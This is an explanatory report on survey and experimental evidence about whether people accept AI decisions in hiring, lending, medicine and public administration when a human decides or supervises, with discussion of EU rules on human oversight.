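# Public willingness to accept AI decisions when a human is in the loop: survey and experimental evidence

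## What counts as a human in the loop, and what counts as acceptance

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. Employers use AI to sort job applications, hospitals use it to read scans, and courts and public agencies use it to estimate risks. Pollsters and researchers have asked people in many countries whether they would accept such decisions, and whether they would be more willing to if a human took part. They usually are. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Swiss adults, describes earlier research as showing a general preference for more human involvement. But researchers use "human involvement" for different arrangements and "acceptance" for different reactions, so two studies that report the same result may have measured different things.

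Hiring is a good example because automated screening is already common there. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite surveys of American human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. They also cite a survey of American, British and German executives. Among executives whose companies had software for managing recruitment, over nine in ten said that it filtered or ranked candidates, and 88% accepted that good applicants lose out because their résumé differs in some detail from the job description.

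### One job, five arrangements

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job and can interview 20 people. If AI decides alone, software reads every application, picks the 20 and sends rejections to the other 980. No person reviews these decisions before they take effect.

The company could add a human overseer who checks the AI's decisions and can change them. A recruiter might review a sample of the rejections each week, or get an alert when the software rejects someone with an unusual background. This is also called a human on the loop. The AI still makes the decisions, and most of them go out unchanged.

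The AI could also screen applicants and leave a human to decide among those who pass. Software might cut 1,000 applicants to 100, and a recruiter would then read those 100 applications and choose 20. The other 900 would get the same result as under AI alone, so they would have no human in the loop, even though the company could plausibly tell them that a person makes its hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues included this arrangement in their experiment and counted it as human involvement. The on-screen description was "AI screens applicants first, human decides", which a job seeker could easily take to mean that a person sees every application.

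If the AI only advises, the software scores all 1,000 files and a recruiter makes every decision with the scores in view. The recruiter is then a human decider, someone who makes the final decision after seeing what the AI advises. But a recruiter with one morning for 1,000 files will probably follow the scores nearly every time. The company then has nominal oversight, which means that oversight exists on paper but the person nearly always approves what the AI proposes.

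Finally, the company could use no AI and have recruiters read every application. People tend to compare AI with this option, although it is a fairly low standard when recruiters are tired from reading hundreds of applications.

Researchers divide this range differently. Baumann and colleagues gave Swiss respondents four options, from human-only decisions to fully autonomous AI, with no separate option for screening. They reserve the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements in which the human has the main authority. The broader meaning used here also covers a recruiter who must approve each rejection letter before it goes out, even if the AI chose whom to reject.

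The decision subject, the person the decision is about, may also have rights that bring in a human. Wang and colleagues tested two: an opt-out, which lets an applicant ask for a human evaluation from the start, and an appeal, which lets a rejected applicant have a person look at the application again. Either can be added to an arrangement that uses AI, but it takes effect only if the applicant uses it. If 30 of the 900 people screened out in the example appeal, a person reads those 30 files, and the software's other 870 rejections stand.

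An appeal also comes after the rejection, so it doesn't put a human in the loop, whereas an opt-out does for those who use it. Neither guarantees a better decision. Wang and colleagues told respondents that a human evaluation or a re-review was available, but not how accurate the human evaluator would be or how well the re-review worked. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about both.

### What studies measure when they measure acceptance

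"Acceptance" can mean at least six different things. In the hiring case, a researcher might measure each one with the questions below.

| Measure | What a researcher might ask or observe |
|---|---|
| Comfort | How comfortable would you feel if AI screened your application? |
| Trust | How far would you rely on this system to judge you correctly? |
| Perceived procedural fairness | How fair is this way of choosing people, whatever the result? |
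| Legitimacy | Does the employer have the right to decide in this way? |
| Intention to comply | If it rejected you, would you go along with that or fight it? |
| Uptake | Does the person choose the AI system when there is a choice? |

The same person can accept AI decisions by one measure and reject them by another. Suppose someone who has been out of work for eight months sees an advertisement from a company that screens applicants by AI alone. She dislikes the idea, and she thinks it unfair because software won't ask about the year she spent caring for her father. She applies anyway because she needs a job, and she won't contest a rejection because she doesn't expect that to help. A researcher who counted applications or asked whether she would comply would find that she accepts AI hiring, while one who asked about fairness would find that she doesn't.

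Conversely, another applicant may trust the software to sort people more accurately than a bored recruiter would. He can still, without contradiction, consider the system illegitimate because he thinks an employer owes every applicant a human reader.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish acceptance from trust. In research on technology adoption, acceptance means a willingness to use, buy or try something, and trust is a separate attitude that may help predict it. Their survey asked about acceptance in that sense, for particular uses of AI. The following chapters use "acceptance" as the general term and report each study's own measure alongside its result.

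Preferring a system is also different from finding it acceptable. Wang and colleagues showed respondents two hiring systems at a time and made them choose one, then asked them to rate each on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. Someone can prefer one system and still rate both completely unacceptable. From the forced choices alone, a reader could tell which system people prefer but not whether they find either acceptable.

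### Who is answering

The applicant, a newspaper reader with an opinion about AI hiring, and the recruiter who uses the software all have different things at stake.

The applicant is the decision subject and could lose a job because of a mistake. The newspaper reader is an outside observer and may be satisfied if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. The recruiter uses the AI's advice and cares whether it saves time and who gets blamed for a bad hire. Wang and colleagues cite Langer and Landers (2021) as evidence that people who are the target of a decision react differently from people who watch. They also note that the main earlier experiment like theirs on human and algorithmic decision-makers, by Bansak and Paulson, asked third parties to evaluate decisions about others. Wang and colleagues instead recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work and asked which system they would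 prefer to be evaluated by.

That is closer to actual acceptance, though still some way from it, since no job depended on the answers. Polls of the general public are harder to classify because they can ask people to answer as citizens ("Should employers be allowed to use AI to reject applicants?") or as possible applicants ("Would you apply to an employer that did?"). Even in the same survey, there is no reason to expect the two questions to produce the same percentage.

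### How the studies work

Baumann and colleagues surveyed Swiss adults through a company that filled quotas for age, gender and language region so that the sample would match the population. Everyone first read the same short explanation of AI, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars, because people otherwise mean very different things by the term. The first questionnaire was opened 2,318 times in early 2022. After 566 respondents dropped out and 238 failed an attention check that required them to tick both "Red" and "Green" whatever colours they liked, 1,514 remained. A second wave with the same questions, in the summer of 2023, ended with 1,488 respondents.

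A poll like this can show how common an opinion is and, if repeated, whether it has shifted, but it is much weaker evidence of why. The release of ChatGPT between the two Swiss waves is the obvious explanation for any change, but many other events in those 17 months could also have contributed. Quotas also correct the sample only for the characteristics they cover. About a third of those who started the first wave are missing from its results, and people who abandon a survey about AI may well view AI differently from those who finish.

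Vignette experiments provide better evidence about causes. Researchers write two or more versions of a short story and randomly assign each participant to read one. For example, in one version software rejects an applicant, and in the other a recruiter does so after seeing the software's score. The wording is otherwise identical. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how fair the decision was. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' average answers can be attributed to the difference in the story.

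If a hiring scenario leaves out how often each arrangement goes wrong, many participants will assume that a recruiter catches mistakes, and the measured effect of "a human" will include that assumption. Stating the same error rate for both versions helps, but then the experiment can't show whether people would still want the human if the human made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work on applicants for this limitation. They point out that a 2023 study by Lavanchy and colleagues, in which applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with a human involved, held performance fixed.

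A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Wang and colleagues' job seekers compared pairs of hiring systems that differed at random in who decides, how often the system wrongly rejects qualified people, and four other features such as the right to appeal. Each person made eight such choices. Because the computer draws every feature independently, the researchers can work out how much each one moves people's choices. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a human decider compared with AI alone it is

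$$\text{AMCE} = \text{average of } \big[\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid \text{human decides}) - \Pr(\text{chosen} \mid \text{AI alone})\big]$$

where the average runs over all respondents and all combinations of the other features. An AMCE of 0.10 means that swapping AI alone for a human decider makes a system ten percentage points more likely to win its comparison.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.2 or 0.3 is larger than it looks, because the measure has a low ceiling. If an applicant cares only whether a human is involved, and tosses a coin when the two systems are alike in that respect, the effect is only 0.5, because the coin tosses dilute it.

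The average effect also doesn't measure how many people prefer a human, as Wang and colleagues warn. Suppose six of ten job seekers lean slightly towards AI alone, with an effect of −0.05 each, and the other four choose purely on whether a human is involved, with an effect of 0.5 each. The average is (6 × −0.05 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.17, a sizeable effect in favour of a human, even though most of the group prefers the AI.

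All of these methods rely on what people say they would do. In experiments with paid choices, by contrast, participants typically forecast something, such as students' test scores, and decide whether to rely on an algorithm or their own judgement, knowing that accurate forecasts earn more money. Psychologists have used these experiments to study algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as or better than a person. Wang and colleagues cite the best-known results, by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err, but are far more willing to use an imperfect one if they can adjust its output, even when the permitted adjustment is too small to improve the forecast much.

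Choices with money at stake are better evidence of uptake than survey answers. But the sums are small, and the participants are nearly always users of the advice rather than the people being decided about. Forecasting a stranger's test score for a bonus is very different from waiting to hear whether software has rejected your own application, so the results may not carry over.

### What European law requires

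Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

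An employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through token human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The AEPD adds that the person needs enough time, and gives the example of an employee who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, which is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day.

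In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The same reasoning might apply to a recruiter who lets a ranking determine who gets an interview, though the case was not about hiring.

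Article 22 is still in force, but the regulation that contains it is being revised. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on a reform (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times). The Commission had proposed a change to Article 22 that the campaign group EDRi said would weaken it (*The Digital Omnibus*). According to EDRi, the change was no longer in an early compromise draft among the member states.

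The AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of such a system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong), override or disregard the system's output, and stop the system. Article 14 requires human oversight but doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

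These rules do not bind employers yet. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to recruitment and the other high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

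The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. People may like having a human in the loop whether or not that human reduces these risks. From here on, "safety" means fewer wrong or harmful decisions. Suppose AI alone wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 qualified applicants. If adding a recruiter lowers that number to 15, hiring has become safer. If adding a recruiter raises it to 25 but applicants report feeling better treated, hiring has become less safe even though acceptance has risen.

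## What opinion polls find when they ask who should decide

In both waves of their survey, Baumann and colleagues named seven decisions and asked Swiss adults who should make each one. Pollsters usually ask instead how people feel about AI in general.

Respondents considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium from someone's claims history, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing from CVs whom to interview, ending a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they picked the "optimal way" to decide from four options. The table shows how the answers split, averaged over the seven decisions.

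| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human decides, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The share of respondents choosing either of the two mixed answers fell from 72% to 67%, and most of the drop was in the option where AI decides and a human checks.

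Baumann and colleagues mostly merge the mixed answers into one category, human-AI collaboration, because they consider those answers very similar. Collaboration is then easily the most popular choice. If the 2023 answers are instead grouped by who makes the decision, 66% favour a human, with or without advice from AI, and 33% favour an AI, with or without a human checking it.

These are shares of answers, not of people, so someone who wants AI to catch fake news but a parole board to decide which prisoners to release counts towards two rows. The average also depends on which decisions the researchers listed. If all seven had been chores like filtering spam, respondents would probably have chosen humans only far less often.

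### From fake news to prisons

About 40% of the Swiss respondents found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news, but only about 3% accepted AI ending a patient's therapy without human oversight. By 2023, about 40% wanted humans alone to make the most serious decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner.

The stakes may partly explain why respondents accepted AI more readily for removing social media posts than for deciding whether to release prisoners. A social network can restore a wrongly deleted post within the hour, while a prisoner wrongly kept inside loses months or years. But stakes don't explain why respondents accepted AI more readily for medical diagnosis than for choosing job candidates to interview, since missing a tumour does more harm than overlooking a candidate. Perhaps people see a diagnosis as either right or wrong, but think sensible recruiters can disagree about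 who deserves an interview. That would fit an earlier finding by Castelo and colleagues, cited by Baumann and colleagues, that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks. Nobody asked the Swiss respondents for their reasons, so this remains a guess.

Opinion also shifted toward more human control over routine financial decisions. On a four-point scale where a higher number means more human control, the average answer rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Hiring was a partial exception, because support for letting AI decide while a human checks rose slightly for choosing interviewees, from 17.7% to 20.1%, but fell for the other decisions.

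### Half of Americans want no AI at all

Americans seem to be more hostile. In July 2026 researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. 34% would let AI assist in hiring without making the final call, and 26% would allow this in parole. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't be involved at all.

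That is well above the Swiss figures, even for prisoner release. The gap might be due to the three years between the surveys, the different countries, or the different answer options. Swiss respondents could choose between two mixed arrangements, and Rutgers gives results for only one. On the parole question, at least 10% of respondents gave an answer other than the three Rutgers reports. Some were presumably unsure, and others may have wanted AI to decide under supervision.

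The Rutgers sample also calls for some caution because its respondents came from an online market research company, not a random draw, and quotas and weights can't fully make up for that. Still, Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, which fits almost exactly with a poll that did use random selection. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 randomly selected adults by telephone in March 2026, and 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. This match doesn't prove that the Rutgers results on parole are right, but a badly skewed sample would probably have been wrong about AI use as well.

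### Britain and the rest of the world

British pollsters have tended to ask about worries and safeguards instead of asking people to choose between decision-making arrangements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) draws on a late-2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. Their most common concerns were that professionals would rely on the technology instead of their own judgement, that it would make errors, and that nobody could see how it reached its decisions. The first concern is about the human in the loop. People who hold it may want a doctor or caseworker involved, but they doubt that this person will keep thinking independently once a machine has given an answer.

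In the same survey of the British public, 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% said this about laws and regulations. An appeal procedure would therefore reassure most people, even though it doesn't put a human in the loop, but they could feel more comfortable with AI and still be unhappy about it.

The polling company Ipsos found that British people are uncomfortable with AI making important decisions, such as assessing welfare benefits or marking exams, without human oversight. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* also lists uses that most people are comfortable with, including improving traffic flow, identifying missing persons and helping to diagnose diseases. In the last two, a person normally acts on what the AI produces. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes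 the same tendency: people support AI more where it seems to add to human ability and less where it seems to replace human judgement.

It is harder to tell how much of this support comes from having a human involved. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) describes a poll of over 2,000 UK adults by the research company Public First. Public First's technology director, Amy Price, said that people were quick to support AI when a human was "in the loop" and someone had clearly explained the use. Because she combined these two conditions, the explanation might account for much of the support. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* also links comfort to a combination of safeguards, including human oversight, data security and explanations of decisions.

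There is little evidence from outside rich Western countries, so it is unclear whether an Indian loan applicant would answer like a Swiss one. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States, 8% covered China and 6% covered India. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together large surveys from more than 30 countries, but its chapter on public opinion has headings on jobs, AI companions, trust and regulation, and none on who should make a decision.

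### Keeping AI under human control is a different question

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). This is weaker evidence of support for a human in the loop than it seems, because respondents were rating a national priority and many may have had in mind machines that escape their makers' control. One of them, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, told their respondents to set aside that film and think of systems already in use.

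Someone who fears runaway machines could strongly favour human control of AI and still be happy for her bank's software to approve an overdraft. Someone without that fear may still insist that a person read his job application. Respondents also rated each priority separately, so they didn't have to give anything up by agreeing, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce.

Other polls concern AI as an assistant. In 2025, 72% of Britons told YouGov, a polling company, that they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without approving each action first. The human in the loop here is the customer, who imagines giving the AI orders, a much more comfortable position than waiting for its verdict. People also seem stricter about the general principle than about particular cases. Only 42% ruled out trusting AI with travel decisions, so at least 30% of respondents rejected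 unapproved action in general but didn't rule out letting AI decide about travel. Some of them may have assumed that they would approve the booking.

Quinnipiac put respondents closer to the position of someone subject to an AI's decisions by asking about work. Eighty percent of Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule, while 15 percent said they would be willing. The poll didn't include a version in which a human manager approves the schedule, so it shows strong dislike of an AI boss but not how much human involvement would reduce that dislike.

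Believing that AI decides well is also different from wanting it to decide. Fewer than 30% of Americans think that generative AI makes the right decisions without human supervision, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). That is still much larger than the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI make the final decision on a job or a loan. Some of the difference must come from the decisions people had in mind. The Wisconsin question didn't name any, so respondents could have been thinking of minor ones, such as what to cook for dinner.

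### Who objects most

Opinion can differ widely within a country. In French-speaking Switzerland, the share who wanted only humans to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% between the two waves, compared with a rise from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French-language and German-language media may have covered AI differently, though they did not analyse the coverage.

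Education also mattered. In 2022, people with only a general education rated AI loan decisions a quarter of a point lower than university graduates did on a five-point acceptability scale. By 2023 the gap had grown to about half a point, as graduates' opinions stayed fairly stable and everyone else's became more negative. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. By 2023 women were clearly more sceptical than men about the two medical decisions and prisoner release. But averaged over all seven decisions, gender, political orientation and digital skill had no significant effect.

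In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Two thirds of Black respondents worried about false accusations. They have good reason to, because such systems have been less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men, according to research the institute cites. People on lower incomes also saw less net benefit in AI across its uses, even after the researchers accounted for other characteristics. So some of the strongest objections come from people who could expect to be harmed by a mistake, and a majority that approves of a system may include few of them.

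American party differences are less stable. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at 46%, so the reversal does not show up in the average.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people much less worried about it. Half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey said they were worried, as did 48% of those who use AI every day. Young people are among the keenest users, but their views of it have worsened fastest. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024.

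### More use and more worry

The Swiss shift towards having only humans decide seems to be part of a wider rise in concern about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two surveys found that the share of British people concerned about AI in assessing welfare claims rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in late 2024. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five of six technologies in the earlier survey, but for only three in the later one. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Rutgers found that the share of American adults who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, over roughly the period in which the share using it rose from 50% to 72%.

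Of these pollsters, only the Swiss researchers asked the public the same question about human and AI roles twice. The others asked general questions about harm and concern, which don't show whether someone who grows more worried about AI wants a human to check it, a ban, or better software. The second Swiss wave closed in August 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI.

### How much depends on the wording

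The Swiss survey shows how much wording matters, because it asked respondents two questions about each decision: which way of deciding would be best, and how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". In 2023, 32% of the acceptability ratings were "rather" or "definitely" acceptable, but only 7% of the choices for the best arrangement went to AI alone. A pollster could therefore truthfully report either that a third of the Swiss accept AI decisions or that hardly anyone wants them.

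People can tolerate arrangements they wouldn't choose, but some respondents probably also imagined a human overseeing the AI, since the acceptability question didn't rule that out. When asked to choose, 33% picked either AI alone or AI with a human checking, almost the same as the share of acceptable ratings. The match could be a coincidence, and the published totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

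Small changes in wording can have a large effect on poll results. DSIT, the British government department for science and technology, found in 2025/26 that 54% of adults were comfortable with businesses using data to uncover patterns and trends. When the stated purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, 77% were comfortable with businesses using the data they collected. The second wording mentions a benefit and calls the decisions "better", which makes it harder to object to.

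Wording can also create or hide a political divide. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had, a gap of 22 points. When the Rutgers team asked at nearly the same time whether AI should be strictly regulated, the gap was 5 points. Because a Republican was president, people answering the Annenberg question were also judging a Republican administration.

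Polls about who should decide are also weak because a mixed option appeals to anyone who is unsure or wants to sound reasonable. Two of the four options in the Swiss survey were mixed, so random answers would have favored collaboration half the time. The actual figure was 67%, which is higher, but not by a huge margin. The appeal of a mixed option can't explain everything, though. In the Rutgers survey, more people rejected AI outright than chose the compromise of AI assistance.

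Baumann and colleagues described oversight to respondents as a human who should "always check the decision and intervene if necessary". They didn't say how long the check would take, what the person would see, or how often anyone would intervene. Nominal oversight could fit this description, though hardly anyone who chose the option can have wanted it. The word "always" also makes the option stricter than the EU's AI Act. As a result, the Swiss respondents weren't asked about an AI that decides while a person reviews a sample of cases, which is a cheap and legally plausible way to run such a system.

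Pollsters rarely say how accurate the AI is, but Quinnipiac did in a question about medical scans. If an AI tool were proven to read scans more accurately than a human, 81% of Americans would still rely on a combination of the two, 14% solely on the human, and 3% solely on the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. But people can trust the AI more than the doctor and still want both, hoping each will catch what the other misses. The pollsters didn't say whether the pair would be more accurate than the AI alone. Only the 14% who chose the human alone clearly preferred the less accurate reader, and even they may not have believed that the AI was more accurate.

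Some of these opinions are probably not very firm. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The national result hardly changed, with 42% expecting a negative impact the first time and 39% the second, but many individuals had moved in one direction or the other. Annenberg didn't ask who should make decisions, but there is little reason to expect steadier answers on that subject, especially about systems people have never come across. Only 18% of the British public had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, and 59% were concerned about it.

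This random wavering mostly cancels out in a sample of 1,500, so it doesn't explain the Swiss rise from 18% to 26%. But it means that a person who ticks "human only" in a survey may well accept something else when a real employer offers it.

Even allowing generously for question wording and changeable answers, a large minority doesn't want AI involved, with or without a human. The share is 14% for the hypothetical scan reader, a quarter of the Swiss answers, and around half of Americans for jobs, loans and parole. These people can't easily avoid AI, because a rejection letter looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans want employers to disclose when AI evaluates applicants or workers. An employer that adds a recruiter to its screening software and says so might satisfy the 34% who would let AI assist, but about half the public would still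 want the software removed.

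## Does it matter whether the human decides or only supervises?

Pollsters who ask about a human in the loop seldom say how much work that human does. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) varied the amount in a vignette experiment with 1,598 Americans from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants judged how public officials make three decisions: whether the police search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons; whether a school admissions board accepts an applicant, based on the applicant's chance of graduating; and where an immigration authority houses a refugee, based on the refugee's chance of finding work there.

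### Four ways to make a government decision

Each participant read about all three decisions but only one of four procedures. In the human-only version, an official studies the case, estimates the risk or the chance of success, and decides. With high human involvement, an algorithm also assesses the case, but the official always does a full analysis before deciding. With low human involvement, the official still has the final say but analyses the case only sometimes, and the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". With AI alone, the algorithm decides and the official can't override it.

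Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), without learning how any case turned out. The table gives the average ratings.

| Procedure | All three decisions | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with high human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human without AI | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| AI with low human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
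| AI alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

High human involvement scored clearly highest and AI alone scored lowest, but the differences are small. The top and bottom averages are 0.56 points apart, about a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 1.55, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations. They express effect sizes as correlations, and the largest, for high involvement versus AI alone, is only 0.155.

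Every average is also above 4, the midpoint of the scale. These participants leaned towards calling it fair for software to order body searches that no officer could stop, whereas fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI have the final say on decisions such as parole. Some of that difference must come from the wording of the questions, as in the Swiss survey. The sample probably matters too, since it was 63% male, mostly under 35 or not much older, well educated, and made up entirely of people who earned money from online tasks.

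Humans were also involved in the school and refugee stories, where an official interviewed the person and gathered the documents before the AI took over. An applicant who never meets anyone might rate the procedure lower.

The low-involvement version is the most interesting of the four because participants knew that the official had the power to decide but mostly didn't use it, which is close to nominal oversight. European regulators might well treat such a decision as automated. Yet participants rated it about as fair as a purely human one (4.84 against 4.89), and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people are fairly open to letting a machine make part of the decision.

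That conclusion needs some care, because the experiment might easily miss a rating difference of a fifth of a point in favor of a purely human procedure. By the study's own calculation, groups of 400 people can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.27 points or more, and only under a lenient test. The overall average also looks like indifference partly because it combines two opposite results. Participants rated the human procedure significantly fairer than low involvement for school admissions but less fair for policing, though the policing difference could be chance.

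Nearly two thirds of the gain in fairness ratings between AI alone and high human involvement came from having the official do more work. Moving from AI alone to low involvement, where the official can overrule the algorithm and occasionally looks at the file, raised ratings by 0.20 points. Moving from low to high involvement, which requires a full analysis every time but leaves the official's powers unchanged, added another 0.36. The 0.20 increase is also less certain. It is statistically significant when all three decisions are pooled, including in a regression that accounts for each person having given three ratings, but not for policing or refugee placement separately.

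High involvement saves no labour, because the official does everything they would do without the software and also reads its assessment. A government that buys an algorithm to clear a backlog will be tempted to choose low involvement, which on these results would keep only about a third of the fairness gain over AI alone.

### When the human is a police officer

For policing, participants rated the human procedure and AI alone almost identically, at 4.51 and 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people had lost trust in police officers after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black people were underrepresented in the local force. If so, human involvement reassures people only when they trust the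 people in that role.

The stories differ in other ways, though. The school decision belonged to a board and the police decision to one senior officer, and people may trust a group more. Searching everybody in a neighbourhood is also a harsh policy, whoever orders it.

Race may have affected the ratings. Black participants, a quarter of the sample, expected more accurate assessments than other participants did (5.65 against 4.75 on a seven-point scale), and the difference held even for AI alone. In Britain, by contrast, Black respondents were especially worried about police facial recognition. But MTurk workers are an unusual group, and the British question was about a different technology.

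### How far beliefs about accuracy explain the ratings

After each fairness rating, participants also rated how accurate they expected the assessment to be. High involvement again scored highest, at 5.2 out of 7, followed by low involvement at 5.01, the human at 4.90 and AI alone at 4.83. The difference between the human and AI alone was not statistically significant, even though participants considered AI alone less fair.

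Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of each fairness difference runs through these beliefs. It splits the effect of a procedure in two:

$$\text{total effect} = \beta_x + \alpha_x \beta_z$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is how much the procedure changes expected accuracy, and $\beta_z$ is how much the fairness rating rises with each extra point of expected accuracy. Their product is the procedure's effect on the fairness rating through expected accuracy, and $\beta_x$ is the rest of its effect.

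Expected accuracy explains a considerable part of the difference in perceived fairness between high human involvement and a human alone. People seem to like having two analyses because they expect two to be more accurate than one. Expected accuracy explains no significant part of the penalty for AI alone compared with a human. Holding it constant barely changes that penalty, but it makes low human involvement look slightly less fair than a purely human procedure, although the difference is only marginally significant. Low involvement therefore gains some perceived fairness from expected accuracy and loses about as much for other reasons.

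This analysis is limited because the researchers measured beliefs about accuracy but didn't control them. Someone who has just called a procedure fair may also call it accurate out of general goodwill, in which case the belief about accuracy wouldn't explain the fairness rating. This is a serious concern for the high-involvement result. It is less of a concern for the result on AI alone, because general dislike of the AI should have lowered its accuracy rating too, and that rating barely fell.

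### A loan experiment in which oversight made no difference

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also expected a human to help, and they preregistered that prediction. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applies online for a bank loan to buy a house or go on holiday and gets a rejection email a few hours later.

Half of the participants read that the process was fully automated. The other half read that it combined AI with human expertise: the AI decided if it was confident, and if it wasn't, a bank employee looked at the case and made the final decision. The researchers also varied whether the email explained the rejection and whether Kim could contest it. Participants then rated seven statements about procedural fairness, including consistency, bias and whether Kim had a say, from −3 to 3.

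The human overseer made essentially no difference to the average of those seven ratings (p = 0.95). This could mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 7.4 times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative they tested, which is conventionally considered moderate evidence for no effect. The stakes didn't change the result, although participants saw the house loan as much more important than the holiday loan.

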